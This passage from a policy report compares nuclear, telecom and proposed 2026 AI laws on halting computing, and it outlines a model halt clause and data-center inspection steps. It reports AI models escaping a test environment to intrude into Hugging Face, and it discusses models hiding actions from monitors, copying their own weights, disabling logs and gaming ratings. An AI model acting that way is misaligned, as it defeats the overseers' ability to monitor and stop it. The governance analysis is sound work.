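NRC staff thought the company had not justified the delay. On November 21, Collins (2001) told the agency's executive director in *Issuance of an Order for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 1* that he intended to issue an immediately effective order to stop the reactor by December 31. The attached draft listed the reasons. The company's visual check in 2000 had missed 24 of the 69 nozzles, and nobody had ever examined four of them. Of the ten comparable plants that had recently inspected their nozzles, nine had found cracking. All six of the other plants from the same manufacturer had both leaks and cracks.

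An "immediately effective" order can still set a later deadline for stopping. Under the draft, the company would have had to comply without waiting for a hearing, but it would have had up to five weeks to stop the reactor.

The NRC never issued the order. Instead, it accepted FirstEnergy's agreement to shut the reactor down by February 16, 2002. On March 7, the company found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the shut-down reactor. Leaking boric acid had eaten through six inches of carbon steel, down to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had given way and the backup systems had failed, the fuel would probably have melted, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

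People still disagree about why the NRC waited. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reported that the agency's inspector general blamed the delay largely on staff worries about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected this in a letter (NRC, 2003), arguing that the staff had drafted the order in case they needed it and that the company's agreement had made it unnecessary.

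Meserve had a point, since Collins had written in November that he remained open to new information and that a voluntary shutdown by the end of December would make an order unnecessary. But the agreed date was almost seven weeks after the deadline in the draft. GAO also found serious faults in how the NRC decided to accept the later date. The agency had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so staff used guidance written for license amendments and did not always follow it. They first judged that the plant failed several of the safety tests, and did not make clear how it later passed them. They underestimated the risk, yet even their estimate exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted. The agency took more than a year to give a rationale for its decision.

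The staff were worried about cracked nozzles and did not know about the hole. The corrosion had probably been developing for several years, so a shutdown in December would have revealed it earlier but not prevented it. Still, the plant ran for almost seven extra weeks with only a thin lining holding back the reactor's water at the hole.

The NRC had the legal power, a drafted order and detailed evidence, but it still did not enforce its own deadline. A regulator can fail to use its power, particularly when the cost of a shutdown is certain and the danger is only estimated. GAO recommended specific guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC disagreed. A rule like the four-month deadline for emergency planning would have forced the agency to make and record a decision, even if it chose to let the plant run.

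### Britain's license condition 31

Britain has a much shorter clause. License condition 31 in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) lets the regulator order a nuclear site's license holder to "shut down any plant, operation or process on the site" by a deadline it sets. The holder cannot restart it without the regulator's consent.

The condition does not specify what must have gone wrong, how much evidence the regulator needs or when the holder may object. *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*, an older guide from the previous regulator, HSE, describes such directions as for matters of "major or immediate safety importance." That suggests restraint, but the license itself lets the regulator act early and stop a single process instead of a whole site. Breaking a license condition is a criminal offense. Another standard condition lets the regulator halt a company's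 internal reorganization. An AI authority could use a similar power to keep an operator from dismissing the night staff who know how to carry out a shutdown.

Inspectors issued a shutdown direction in May 1998 at Dounreay, a nuclear fuel reprocessing site in Scotland. After a power failure on May 7, the operator, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, suspended reprocessing on its own initiative the next day. The inspectors then ordered it to keep all processing in the fuel cycle area shut down, except what was needed to keep the facility safe. According to ministers' answers in Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament, the inspectors also told the operator to suspend excavation permits and preserve evidence for their investigation.

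Although the operator had already stopped, the direction meant that it could no longer decide for itself when to resume. It needed consent and first had to show that the plants were safe to restart, which would involve checking the electrical supply and looking for contamination, as The Herald's *Safety fear triggers Dounreay shutdown* reported. If an AI company voluntarily suspended risky work after an incident, a similar direction would stop it from resuming without consent.

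### Closing stations and networks in an emergency

The broadest emergency power in American telecom law is Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president close radio stations, remove their equipment or place them under government control. The president must judge the step necessary for national security or defense, and must either have proclaimed a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency, or be acting to preserve American neutrality. If the government takes over a station's equipment, it owes the owner just compensation.

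The power over wired networks is narrower. Congress added it in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It requires a proclaimed state or threat of war and expires no later than six months after the war or threat ends. Congress can end it sooner.

A government lawyer might argue that the fiber-optic cables running into a data center are a "facility or station for wire communication," which Section 706 covers. The argument would be harder to make for chips training a model, because they don't carry messages. Cutting the cables would leave the chips running, so Section 706 might help isolate a cluster in wartime but is a poor substitute for a halt order. A separate American protocol for interrupting cellular service also covers communication, not computing.

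The British power is easier to use. Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 applies when the Secretary of State reasonably believes that suspending a provider is necessary for national security or to protect the public from a threat to safety or health. The minister directs Ofcom, and Ofcom must then suspend or restrict the provider's right to run its networks or services. The suspension starts when Ofcom notifies the provider and lasts indefinitely, unless Ofcom's direction sets other terms. Ofcom must give the provider a chance to object and propose remedies, but only after issuing the direction, and then as soon as practicable. It can also require the provider to compensate customers.

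Most British telecom providers hold no individual license for their networks. The law gives them a general right to operate if they meet certain conditions, and section 132 lets the government suspend that right. Parliament could create a similar power over data centers without first setting up full licensing, but regulators would then not check operators before they open.

### Revoking China Telecom Americas' authority

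Revoking a license is a slower way to stop a company. Section 214 of the Communications Act requires a company to have authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecom regulator, to carry international calls and data as a common carrier. China Telecom Americas, a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, had held such authorization for almost 20 years. In 2007 it gave the US government written assurances about security, and the FCC made compliance with them a condition of the authorization.

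In April 2020 the Justice Department and other agencies recommended that the FCC revoke the authorization. After exchanging written arguments with the company, the FCC voted to revoke it on October 26, 2021. It concluded that the Chinese government's control over the company created a risk that American communications would be spied on or disrupted. It also found that the company had willfully broken two of its five assurances: to take all practicable measures to prevent unauthorized access to American records, and to notify the government of certain applications to the FCC. The company denied wrongdoing.

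The FCC published the order on November 2 and gave the company 60 days to stop the affected services, which left customers time to find another carrier. A federal appeals court refused to suspend the order while it considered the case. On December 20, 2022, the court upheld the revocation and rejected the company's argument that the FCC should have held a live hearing.

China Telecom Americas' 2007 assurances had been a weak safeguard for much of that time. A Senate subcommittee reported in June 2020 that the officials responsible for monitoring the company had made only two site visits since it gave the assurances. An AI developer's written promise to obey halt orders could be just as weak if nobody checked that the developer could obey them. The revocation also did not stop China Telecom Americas from offering data center services that did not need section 214 authorization.

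The process took about 18 months from the recommendation to the vote, plus the 60 days. That is reasonable for a company whose ownership makes it a lasting security risk, but it would be too slow to stop a training run that finishes in three weeks.

### India's internet shutdowns

Governments in India can easily order telecom services to stop. The Telecommunications Act 2023 lets the national and state governments suspend services in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. They must consider the suspension necessary or expedient for a purpose listed in the Act, such as protecting national security, keeping public order or preventing incitement to crime. Earlier governments relied on a similar power in the Indian Telegraph Act of 1885 and on suspension rules made under it in 2017.

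In August 2019 the Indian government cut phone and internet service in Jammu and Kashmir as it ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, the executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the restrictions because her journalists could not work. On January 10, 2020, the Supreme Court held in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet, that the government may not suspend service indefinitely, and that any suspension must be proportionate. The court also required governments to publish their suspension orders so that people can challenge them in court.

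The Court told officials to review their own restrictions but did not order the government to reconnect the region. High-speed mobile internet did not return throughout Jammu and Kashmir until February 2021, more than a year later.

Under new suspension rules from November 2024, a senior official, normally the national or a state home secretary, must issue any shutdown order. The order must give reasons, define the affected area and last no more than 15 days, a limit the government first adopted in 2020. In urgent cases a lower-ranking official can issue the order, but it lapses unless a senior official confirms it within 24 hours. A review committee then examines the order, but all its members are government officials, so it is not independent.

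In *Emboldened Offenders, Endangered Communities*, the digital rights group Access Now (2025) counted 84 internet shutdowns in India in 2024, second only to Myanmar's 85. India's total was down from 116 in 2023, but it came almost five years after the Supreme Court had called for restraint. Some shutdowns were for reasons far removed from a national emergency, as when the state of Jharkhand cut mobile internet in September 2024 to prevent cheating in a recruitment exam. Access Now campaigns against shutdowns, and its count includes partial and local ones, but even a much lower figure would mean that officials use the power routinely.

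Indian officials and the NRC seem to have faced opposite incentives. An official who cuts the internet may avoid blame for a riot, while the harm falls on millions of people who have little say. NRC staff deciding about Davis-Besse were dealing with one company that would clearly lose money and could fight an order. An authority with the power to order AI halts might hesitate to stop a rich developer's training run but be too quick to switch off a public chatbot during a political crisis.

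### Which features would suit a data center

These powers differ in who can order a stop, what must happen first and how long it lasts:

| Power | Who orders it | Trigger | Speed | Scope | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC order, § 2.202 | NRC | Violation, hazard or other sufficient facts | Deadline in the order, before a hearing if urgent or willful | Part or all of the licensed activity | Set by the order |
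| US nuclear war clause | NRC | War or emergency that Congress declares | No waiting period stated | Any NRC license under the Atomic Energy Act | No limit stated |
| UK license condition 31 | Nuclear regulator | None stated | Deadline in the direction | Any plant, operation or process on the site | Until the regulator consents to a restart |
| US section 706 | President | Proclaimed war or threat of war; for radio, also other emergencies | No waiting period stated | Radio stations or wired facilities | For wired facilities, up to six months after the threat ends |
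| FCC revocation | FCC | Authorization no longer in the public interest | 18 months plus 60 days for China Telecom Americas | Services that need the authorization | Permanent |
| UK section 132 | Secretary of State, through Ofcom | Threat to national security, public safety or health | On notice to the provider | All or some networks and services | Indefinite by default |
| India's 2024 rules | Senior national or state official | Public emergency or public safety | No waiting period stated | Services in a defined area | Up to 15 days per order |

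Of the rules in the table, only India's limit each order to a fixed number of days, yet Indian officials used their power most often. A time limit evidently does little if an official can issue another order. Condition 31 instead requires the regulator's consent before a restart, which works only if the regulator is competent and willing to consent once the danger has passed.

The war powers would be the least useful for AI. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, described earlier, unfolded over a weekend. Congress would be unlikely to declare a national emergency that quickly, and the president would have little reason to proclaim a threat of war over an incident that two companies had already contained. The ordinary NRC order fits better because it requires only a hazard and a written explanation and can take effect before a hearing.

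But the NRC's pace suits a reactor because physical defects usually stay where they are. Inspectors could still find the hole at Davis-Besse in March. A training run changes every hour, and its operator can delete the records or move the finished weights to another country. If a run the size of Grok 4's took one to three weeks at Abilene, as estimated earlier, the operator could complete two or more in the seven weeks between the NRC's deadline and the date it accepted. Even the week between the tip about Peach Bottom and the order could be too long.

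A data center can safely stop faster than a nuclear plant. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction ends, so a plant needs working pumps and trained staff throughout a shutdown, whereas AI chips stop producing heat when they are switched off. A developer that regularly saves its training progress loses only the work since the last save, plus the time and rent for idle machines. The operator has no physical reason to take 36 hours, though it must still protect other tenants' jobs.

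A stopped reactor is also easier to contain than a stopped AI cluster, because its owner cannot copy it to another site. An authority that halts a cluster has to find out where the model weights are and whether the same job is running elsewhere. The British power to stop "any plant, operation or process" is therefore too narrow in one respect for AI data centers, because it applies only on the licensed site.

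The telecom cases matter more for inference than for training. Few people lose a service when a training run stops, so most of the Indian court's concerns about speech would not apply. Stopping a popular model could interrupt the work of journalists, hospitals and small businesses within minutes. Before cutting off such a service, an authority should have to show why it could not stop only the dangerous customer or feature. It might also give everybody else time to switch to another model, as the FCC gave China Telecom Americas' customers time to switch providers.

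## A halt-order clause for AI data centers

A halt-order clause must specify who may order computing to stop, what that official must find first, who receives the order, which jobs it covers, how it is delivered, how long it lasts and which services may continue. American and British legislators each proposed a version in 2026. Both proposals are better suited to a public AI service that has gone wrong than to a model still in training.

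### What an order has to contain

A minister can see intelligence reports and has to answer to a legislature for mistakes. A specialist regulator is more likely to understand a training log and less likely to be thinking about the next election. India's internet shutdowns support giving a regulator the power to order a halt, though the NRC's hesitation over Davis-Besse is a reason to make the regulator explain itself when it does nothing.

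The finding can concern a past event or a possible future one. Past events are easier to prove, but an authority that must wait for an event to occur may act too late.

A government amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is a useful model for the halt order itself. The amendment, printed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), would let the Secretary of State direct certain companies to stop using a supplier whose goods or services endanger national security. Each direction would have to name the company, the supplier and the goods or services, state when it takes effect, and allow a reasonable time for each thing the company must do. The Secretary of State would give reasons unless doing so would harm national security.

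The recipient of an AI halt order also needs a way to verify that it is genuine, because a forged order could shut down a competitor's cluster or cut off a hospital's software. This requires a secure channel for receiving orders and a contact at the authority whom the recipient can call back to confirm them.

A halt order can cover one dangerous system, based on evidence about that system, or it can bind every license holder at once, including those that have done nothing wrong. A government might want a general halt if researchers found that a common training method taught models to hide what they were doing. A general halt would also be fairer to competitors, since halting a single developer gives its rivals time to catch up. But it would cost far more. If a Blackwell chip rents for $4 an hour, a day's pause at Abilene alone would waste about $38 million of computing.

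Regulators can bind a whole industry by sending every company the same order, as the NRC did in March 2012 when it told all American power reactor operators to prepare for disasters like Fukushima. Halting an industry is a much bigger step than making it buy safety equipment. A general halt should have its own clause, with a more senior decision-maker and a short time limit, so that an official cannot order one under a power meant for a single rogue model.

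### The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department's export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, described earlier, show what happens when a company cannot carry out an order as written. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for all users because it could not tell which of them were foreign nationals.

An AI company usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location. None of these proves nationality, because a French citizen may live in Texas. Collecting passports from every user would take a long time. The company risks punishment if it lets the wrong person in, but loses only some business if it locks out too many people. If an order depends on a distinction the company cannot check, the cautious response is to shut off the service for everyone.

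The effects also reached Britain. In the House of Commons on June 16, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked how the government would keep foreign decisions from derailing its plans for digital public services. Her example was the loss of access to Fable 5, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

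An order should therefore use distinctions that already exist in the recipient's records, such as the model version, customer account, access key or job number. If a government expects to restrict users by nationality, it has to make companies record nationality beforehand. Before signing an order, the authority can call the company to ask how it would comply and what else would stop. There is usually time for this even in an emergency, and such a call might have kept service running for Anthropic's American customers.

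### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu introduced H.R. 9917, a bill that is not yet law, in July 2026. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a shutdown power, exercised through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The bill does not create a license, but with some changes the same power could become a license condition.

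The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. At $4 per chip-hour, one of Abilene's 50,000-chip buildings uses $200,000 of computing an hour:

$100,000,000 ÷ $200,000 per hour = 500 hours

A model training there could thus spend its first three weeks outside the definition.

The bill would cover a company only if it operates such a system, offers it to third parties through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would not cover a developer with a powerful first model and no sales, or a company that only runs the building. The bill also exempts companies that offer their systems only for personal, academic or noncommercial use. The Secretary would update the definitions every year and could widen them but could not remove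 that exemption.

To issue an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage.
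- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gets access to its own weights without permission.

Only the type of incident involving deaths or economic damage requires harm. The finding must concern a past event, but the Secretary could still act before any harm occurred if a model had concealed something from a monitor.

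The order must be proportionate to the incident's "nature and immediacy." It could suspend one account, stop all inference or shut the system down completely. It would take effect immediately, and a request for reconsideration would not pause it. The bill sets no end date for an order.

After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model weights and the telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. It must also tell users how the order affects them and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Investigators need the weights to reproduce the behavior, and a false alarm should not destroy a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Because a preserved model can still be stolen or restarted, the order should also specify who may open the files, much as OpenAI encrypted its prototype and restricted access to it after the July incident.

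The bill's routine reporting deadline is too long for incidents during training. A company has 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, and a training run the size of Grok 4's could finish within that time.

### Unreleased models and structured testing

It is unclear whether the bill would apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The customer and revenue tests both refer to "such technology," which suggests that the government's power covers only systems a company sells. On that reading, it would not cover an internal training run.

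On a broader reading, a company qualifies through its public models, and the government can then reach any of the company's other systems that pass the $100 million test. The definition of a covered system supports this reading because it does not mention release. The revenue test also supports it, because it looks at the previous calendar year. If that test applied to each model separately, every new model would be exempt in its first year, which Congress is very unlikely to intend.

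A government lawyer might reasonably not want a license to depend on that argument. Another weakness is that the bill's list of actions leaves out stopping training. It covers only stopping inference, cutting off users and shutting down the system, so to halt a training run the Secretary would have to argue that an unfinished model is a system that can be shut down.

The July intrusion into Hugging Face exposes a second gap in the bill. All four kinds of incident exclude events during red-teaming or "other structured testing." Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The bill's definition requires a controlled environment for red-teaming, but the bill does not define other structured testing. Its text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for the intrusion, so Lieu's staff probably did not have the case in mind.

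OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test when they left their isolated environment, so OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode was structured testing and therefore exempt. The exemption probably ended when the models left that environment, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The Secretary would still have needed to show an unintended goal, and OpenAI could have replied that it had set the test whose answers the models were trying to get. An order against the unreleased prototype would also have depended on the broader reading of the bill. The Secretary might have won all three arguments, but it would be better to settle them before an emergency.

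The exclusion does have a good purpose. Developers need to provoke bad behavior in the laboratory, and they would test less if succeeding could lead to a shutdown. A clause could protect a test as long as its effects stay inside an environment the developer controls.

The bill does not permit a general halt, because each order goes to "the covered entity at issue." To halt every company, the Secretary would need a separate incident for each one.

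### Alex Sobel's amendment in Britain

Sobel, a Labour MP, worked with ControlAI on NC12, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven other MPs from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents signed it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes Sobel's warning that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts." The amendment mentions superintelligence only as a subject for the government's six-monthly reports, and this does not affect when ministers could act.

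UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), known as NC12, would have allowed regulations letting the Secretary of State shut down data centers or the AI systems they use or deploy. Passing NC12 would not have created the power immediately, because ministers would still have had to write the regulations.

The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that all three parts of the emergency test are met. First, the security or operation of a relevant computer network must have been compromised. Second, an AI system used or deployed by a data center must have caused or contributed to the compromise. Third, the compromise must pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

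This threshold is much higher than the American bill's. A model that had only hidden something from its monitors would not meet it, nor would the July intrusion, which the two companies contained before it threatened anything on that scale. The threshold is lower in one respect, because the Bill's definition of a compromise includes anything that enables unauthorized access to a system. The minister might therefore be able to act once a model had opened a way into a power company's network, before anyone used it.

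NC12 defines "used or deployed" as available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to operators of essential services. A model in training normally has neither kind of user. If such a model escaped from a data center near London and attacked the electricity grid, the emergency test would not be met because nobody had released the model. Yet NC12 would also require data centers used for training to install shutdown equipment, even though the minister might have no power to order its use.

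In an emergency, the minister could shut down "data centres," and the text does not limit this to the ones running the dangerous system. A minister could try to use the power to order a general halt. The regulations might rule that out, and a court might find such an order disproportionate, but Parliament should settle the point.

Within seven days of giving a direction, the minister would have to send Parliament a report explaining the reasons for it and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The American bill also requires a report to the legislature but sets no deadline for it. NC12 sets no end date for the direction and does not require Parliament to approve it, so a minister could keep the data center shut even if both Houses opposed the direction.

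### From the Commons to the Lords

The Commons debated NC12 on June 16 with many other amendments. MPs voted on three of the others and rejected all three, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs did not vote on NC12, and the Bill went to the House of Lords without it.

UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a revised version proposed by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. Its main improvement was to place duties on AI providers as well as data center operators. An operator that rents out space might have to cut power to an entire hall to stop one model, whereas the provider can stop it without affecting other customers. However, the revised version covered only AI systems "deployed on a substantial scale," so it still left out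 unreleased models.

ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it compromised critical infrastructure. But the text required a compromise to exist already, so it would not quite have allowed this.

He also proposed a separate power for the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, that comes closer to a license condition. The institute could set safety standards for frontier systems, inspect them and make a provider suspend any system that failed to meet the standards. It would need only a material risk to the networks behind essential services, not an emergency. But this power, too, would suspend only a system's "provision or deployment", not its training.

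By September 11 the government had rejected the kill switch. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model there would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere (quoted in Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect Britain from superintelligence built in America.

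Although this is a good reason not to rely on the power, it is a weaker argument against having it. If a model running in a British data center were attacking hospitals, stopping the model would at least interrupt the attack. The government is right that a direction to a British data center would achieve nothing against a model running in Virginia.

The government's own amendment on suppliers might do more in that case. It would apply wherever the supplier was based, so a minister could probably tell British power companies to stop using a dangerous American model. Such an order would stop the customers whose failure would do the most harm from using the model, without affecting the chips it runs on.

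In September, ministers also declined to support Sobel's separate bill to ban the development of superintelligence, but said they were exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). On October 19 the government proposed its own clause for investigating AI security incidents (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still before Parliament in late November, so no last-resort shutdown power was in force.

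### California's expert panel

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included shutdown duties. He returned to the idea with an executive order on September 18, 2026. Five days later he named four experts to advise on the recommendations the order required: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the scholars Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. One proposal before them would require companies to develop an emergency shutoff for frontier models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Another would place independent assessors inside the companies to check their safety work.

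A duty to build a shutoff does not settle who may order the company to use it. If only the company can decide, it is better equipped for an emergency, but the state still cannot order a halt. The assessors could help the state decide when to order one, because they might notice a dangerous training run before any customer could.

### Vague triggers and false alarms

Critics of these powers can argue that the American bill's loss-of-control scenario is too broad, because AI systems often do things that nobody intended. A customer service program that gives unauthorized refunds to get better ratings is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, but few people would want Homeland Security to shut it down. "Concealment of an intention" is even harder to apply, since officials would have to establish what a model intended.

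Triggers based on observable acts are easier to apply because an inspector can check whether a model used a password nobody gave it, started jobs nobody requested, copied its own weights or disabled a log. A fixed list will miss some new dangers, so a general category is still necessary. The clause could limit orders under that category to a short pause while officials look for better evidence.

False alarms would be common even with good triggers, because real emergencies should be rare. Suppose an authority watches 20 clusters for 50 weeks, or 1,000 cluster-weeks, and one real emergency occurs. Its warning system catches 90% of emergencies and gives a false alarm in 1% of ordinary weeks. The authority should then expect 0.9 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so the chance that any one alarm is real is:

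0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 10) ≈ 8%

An authority that waited until it was probably right would ignore every alarm. But pausing a 50,000-chip building for a day costs only about $4.8 million in computing. If a real emergency would cause $100 million of damage, and the pause would prevent it, then pausing is worthwhile once the chance of a real emergency exceeds:

$4.8 million ÷ $100 million ≈ 5%

These inputs are invented, and a delayed product launch would add to the cost. But a short pause in training is cheap enough that an authority could be wrong most of the time and still do more good than harm. The same evidence could not justify a month's halt, which would cost about 30 times as much.

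### Hospitals, utilities and graded orders

Stopping a public AI service by mistake is more serious, because people who had nothing to do with the danger depend on it. NC12 handles this badly. Supplying operators of essential services is one of the two criteria that bring an AI system under NC12, but it neither exempts those operators nor requires anyone to arrange a backup. A minister's halt order could cause the kind of hospital computer failure that Britain's 2022 heatwave caused.

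The American bill is drafted more carefully. When writing rules on what companies must be able to do, the Secretary must consider measures that include slowing a system, limiting its computing power, disabling one capability, suspending it, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But these duties don't apply to the emergency order itself, which only has to be proportionate.

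Graded orders work best against human misuse. If criminals are using a model to write malicious software, the company can close their accounts or disable the feature they are using. Graded orders work less well against a model that is acting on its own. Even at a tenth of its speed, the system that attacked Hugging Face could have taken thousands of actions in a weekend. When the evidence supports a full stop, an authority must be free to order one without trying milder measures first.

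Essential services such as hospitals and utilities should register in advance and test a fallback, so that a halt order can allow them extra time to switch. The fallback could be an older model, ordinary software or staff with paper forms. An older model is a poor fallback if it has the same flaw as the halted one, so at least some services need a fallback that does not use AI. Exempting essential services altogether would be a mistake. If a model has started breaking into networks, a hospital's network is one of the last places it should stay connected. An exemption would also give companies a reason to describe as many customers as possible as essential.

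### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration and comes from no bill or license:

1. The authority may order a license holder to stop named computing if it has written evidence that a model has gained access or started work without authorization, has resisted monitoring or shutdown, or is contributing to serious harm. This applies to models in training, in internal use or on sale. It applies to a test only if the effects leave the environment the developer controls.
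2. The order must identify the model, jobs or accounts in terms that appear in the holder's records. If the holder cannot stop them separately, it must immediately tell the authority what else would stop, and the authority must decide whether to proceed.
3. The holder must stop the named computing within 15 minutes of confirming that the order is genuine. It must keep the model weights and logs and let nobody run the model.
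4. The order may give registered essential services up to 24 hours to move to their fallback.
5. The order lasts up to 72 hours. A different senior official may extend it by up to 14 days at a time, each time on new evidence.
6. The authority may not use this clause to halt all license holders. That requires a separate law.

Suppose a training run uses 20,000 of the 50,000 chips in a rented building. The logs record that the run has created a login for a storage system in another building. The authority issues a halt order that lists the run's job number and the login. The operator stops the 20,000 chips, while tenants using the other 30,000 keep working. At $4 per chip-hour, a full 72-hour halt would waste about $5.8 million of computing. If the login turns out to come from an engineer's forgotten script, the developer can resume from the last saved version once the order ends.

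Suppose a model answers questions for millions of people and summarizes patient notes in 40 hospitals, and criminals are using it through a dozen accounts to attack water companies. The first order covers only those accounts, because the evidence concerns the people using them, and the hospitals are unaffected. Two days later, investigators find the model launching similar attacks from accounts whose owners never asked it to. The second order covers the model version, and the public loses access within 15 minutes. The hospitals have until the next day to switch to ordinary software, and the model's internet access is cut off in the meantime.

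## On-site inspection rights

An authority has to know which machines exist before it can order them to halt, and someone has to confirm afterward that they stopped. Inspectors who can enter the building can check both more easily. Barnett and colleagues gave periodic data center inspections their top grade for technical readiness, but a license would still have to specify when inspectors may arrive, what they may see and how much they may learn about the companies inside.

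### What an inspector has to establish

The most basic check is whether the chips that the operator declared are in the building, since a missing chip may be running at an unlicensed site. One building at Abilene holds 50,000 chips, or about 694 racks of 72. An inspector doesn't have to open every rack. If the operator had emptied 35 of them and the inspector chose 56 racks at random, the chance of missing all 35 would be:

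659/694 × 658/693 × … × 604/639 ≈ 5%

The inspector would therefore catch the operator about 95% of the time. If the operator had emptied only seven racks, which hold 504 chips, the inspector would need to open about 240 racks to have the same chance of catching it.

Undeclared chips are harder to find because they are not on the list from which inspectors draw samples. An inspector has to walk through every room, compare it with the floor plans, and follow the power cables and coolant pipes. Electricity meters are of limited help while the declared chips are running. At 2.06 kilowatts per chip, a busy 50,000-chip building draws about 103 megawatts, so a meter with a 1% error could miss 500 hidden chips. The meter is much more useful when the declared chips are switched off, because the operator then has to account for any large remaining load.

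The wiring and meters also have to match the plans. A power feed that bypasses the meter could supply hidden chips, or keep a hall running after the operator had supposedly cut its power. An unlisted network cable could connect the hall to a second building, allowing chips in both to train one model.

An inspector can test whether the logs are genuine by running a small job on chips chosen that morning and checking whether it appears in them. This catches a logging system that misses jobs, but not an operator that logs honestly only during visits. Comparing several months of logged activity with power readings is a better way to detect such an operator. Shutdown equipment needs a live trial, because a labeled switch may control only one of two power supplies.

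Inspectors cannot tell from these checks how dangerous a model is, because the racks look the same whatever is running on them. Judging a model takes different specialists and usually access to the model itself.

### One visit, from notice to report

The following visit to one Abilene-sized building is a hypothetical example, because neither the American nor the British government routinely inspects AI clusters in this way. The team consists of a lead inspector, an electrical engineer, a network engineer and a specialist in scheduling software.

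1. **Preparation.** The authority compares the operator's latest declaration with sales records and past meter readings. It draws 56 rack numbers at random and keeps them secret.
2. **Notice.** A full rack weighs more than a metric ton and is connected to coolant pipes, so an operator could not clear a hall overnight. It could delete a job in seconds. The authority might therefore give a day's notice of a routine chip count, but none when it wants to see logs or running jobs.
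3. **Arrival.** Guards check the inspectors' identities against a list that the authority keeps current. Before the safety briefing, the software specialist computes a digital fingerprint of the logs, a short code that would change if anybody edited them. The logs stay with the operator.
4. **Racks.** Two inspectors read serial numbers and ask the chips to sign a random number with a secret key, which Nvidia builds into its recent data center chips. At a few racks, the operator first moves the work elsewhere and the inspectors unplug the outside connection, so that chips in another building cannot answer instead.
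5. **Power and network.** The engineers trace cables from the substation, turbines and generators to the hall, then check the links that leave it.
6. **Live tests.** The software specialist runs the test job and finds it in the log. The operator shuts down one row of racks while the electrical engineer watches the meter.
7. **Interviews.** The lead inspector talks to the night staff without their managers and asks what they would do if a halt order arrived.
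8. **Report.** The team reports any urgent danger to the authority the same day. The operator gets a draft within two weeks and can correct facts and mark trade secrets, but it cannot remove a finding. The final report sets a deadline for each repair.

At ten minutes a rack, the two inspectors working separately would finish 56 racks in under five hours. A sample of 240 would take each of them 20 hours, so an authority should probably reserve samples that large for sites it already suspects.

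### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC stations its own employees at American nuclear plants. Under 10 CFR 50.70, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 50.70*, every license holder must permit inspection of its records, premises and activities. The company must also provide rent-free office space for the inspectors' exclusive use, with heat, light and cleaning. The suggested size is 250 square feet at a site with one reactor, and the office must be private enough that nobody can watch or overhear the people inside.

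A resident inspector must have "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees," after an identity check and subject to the plant's security and radiation precautions. The NRC chose the comparison with employees because commenters on a draft recommended it. Some disagreement remained, and in October 1979 the company that ran the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin wrote about an inspector who had questioned its entry procedures. The NRC took the position that inspectors must be able to enter most areas immediately and without an escort.

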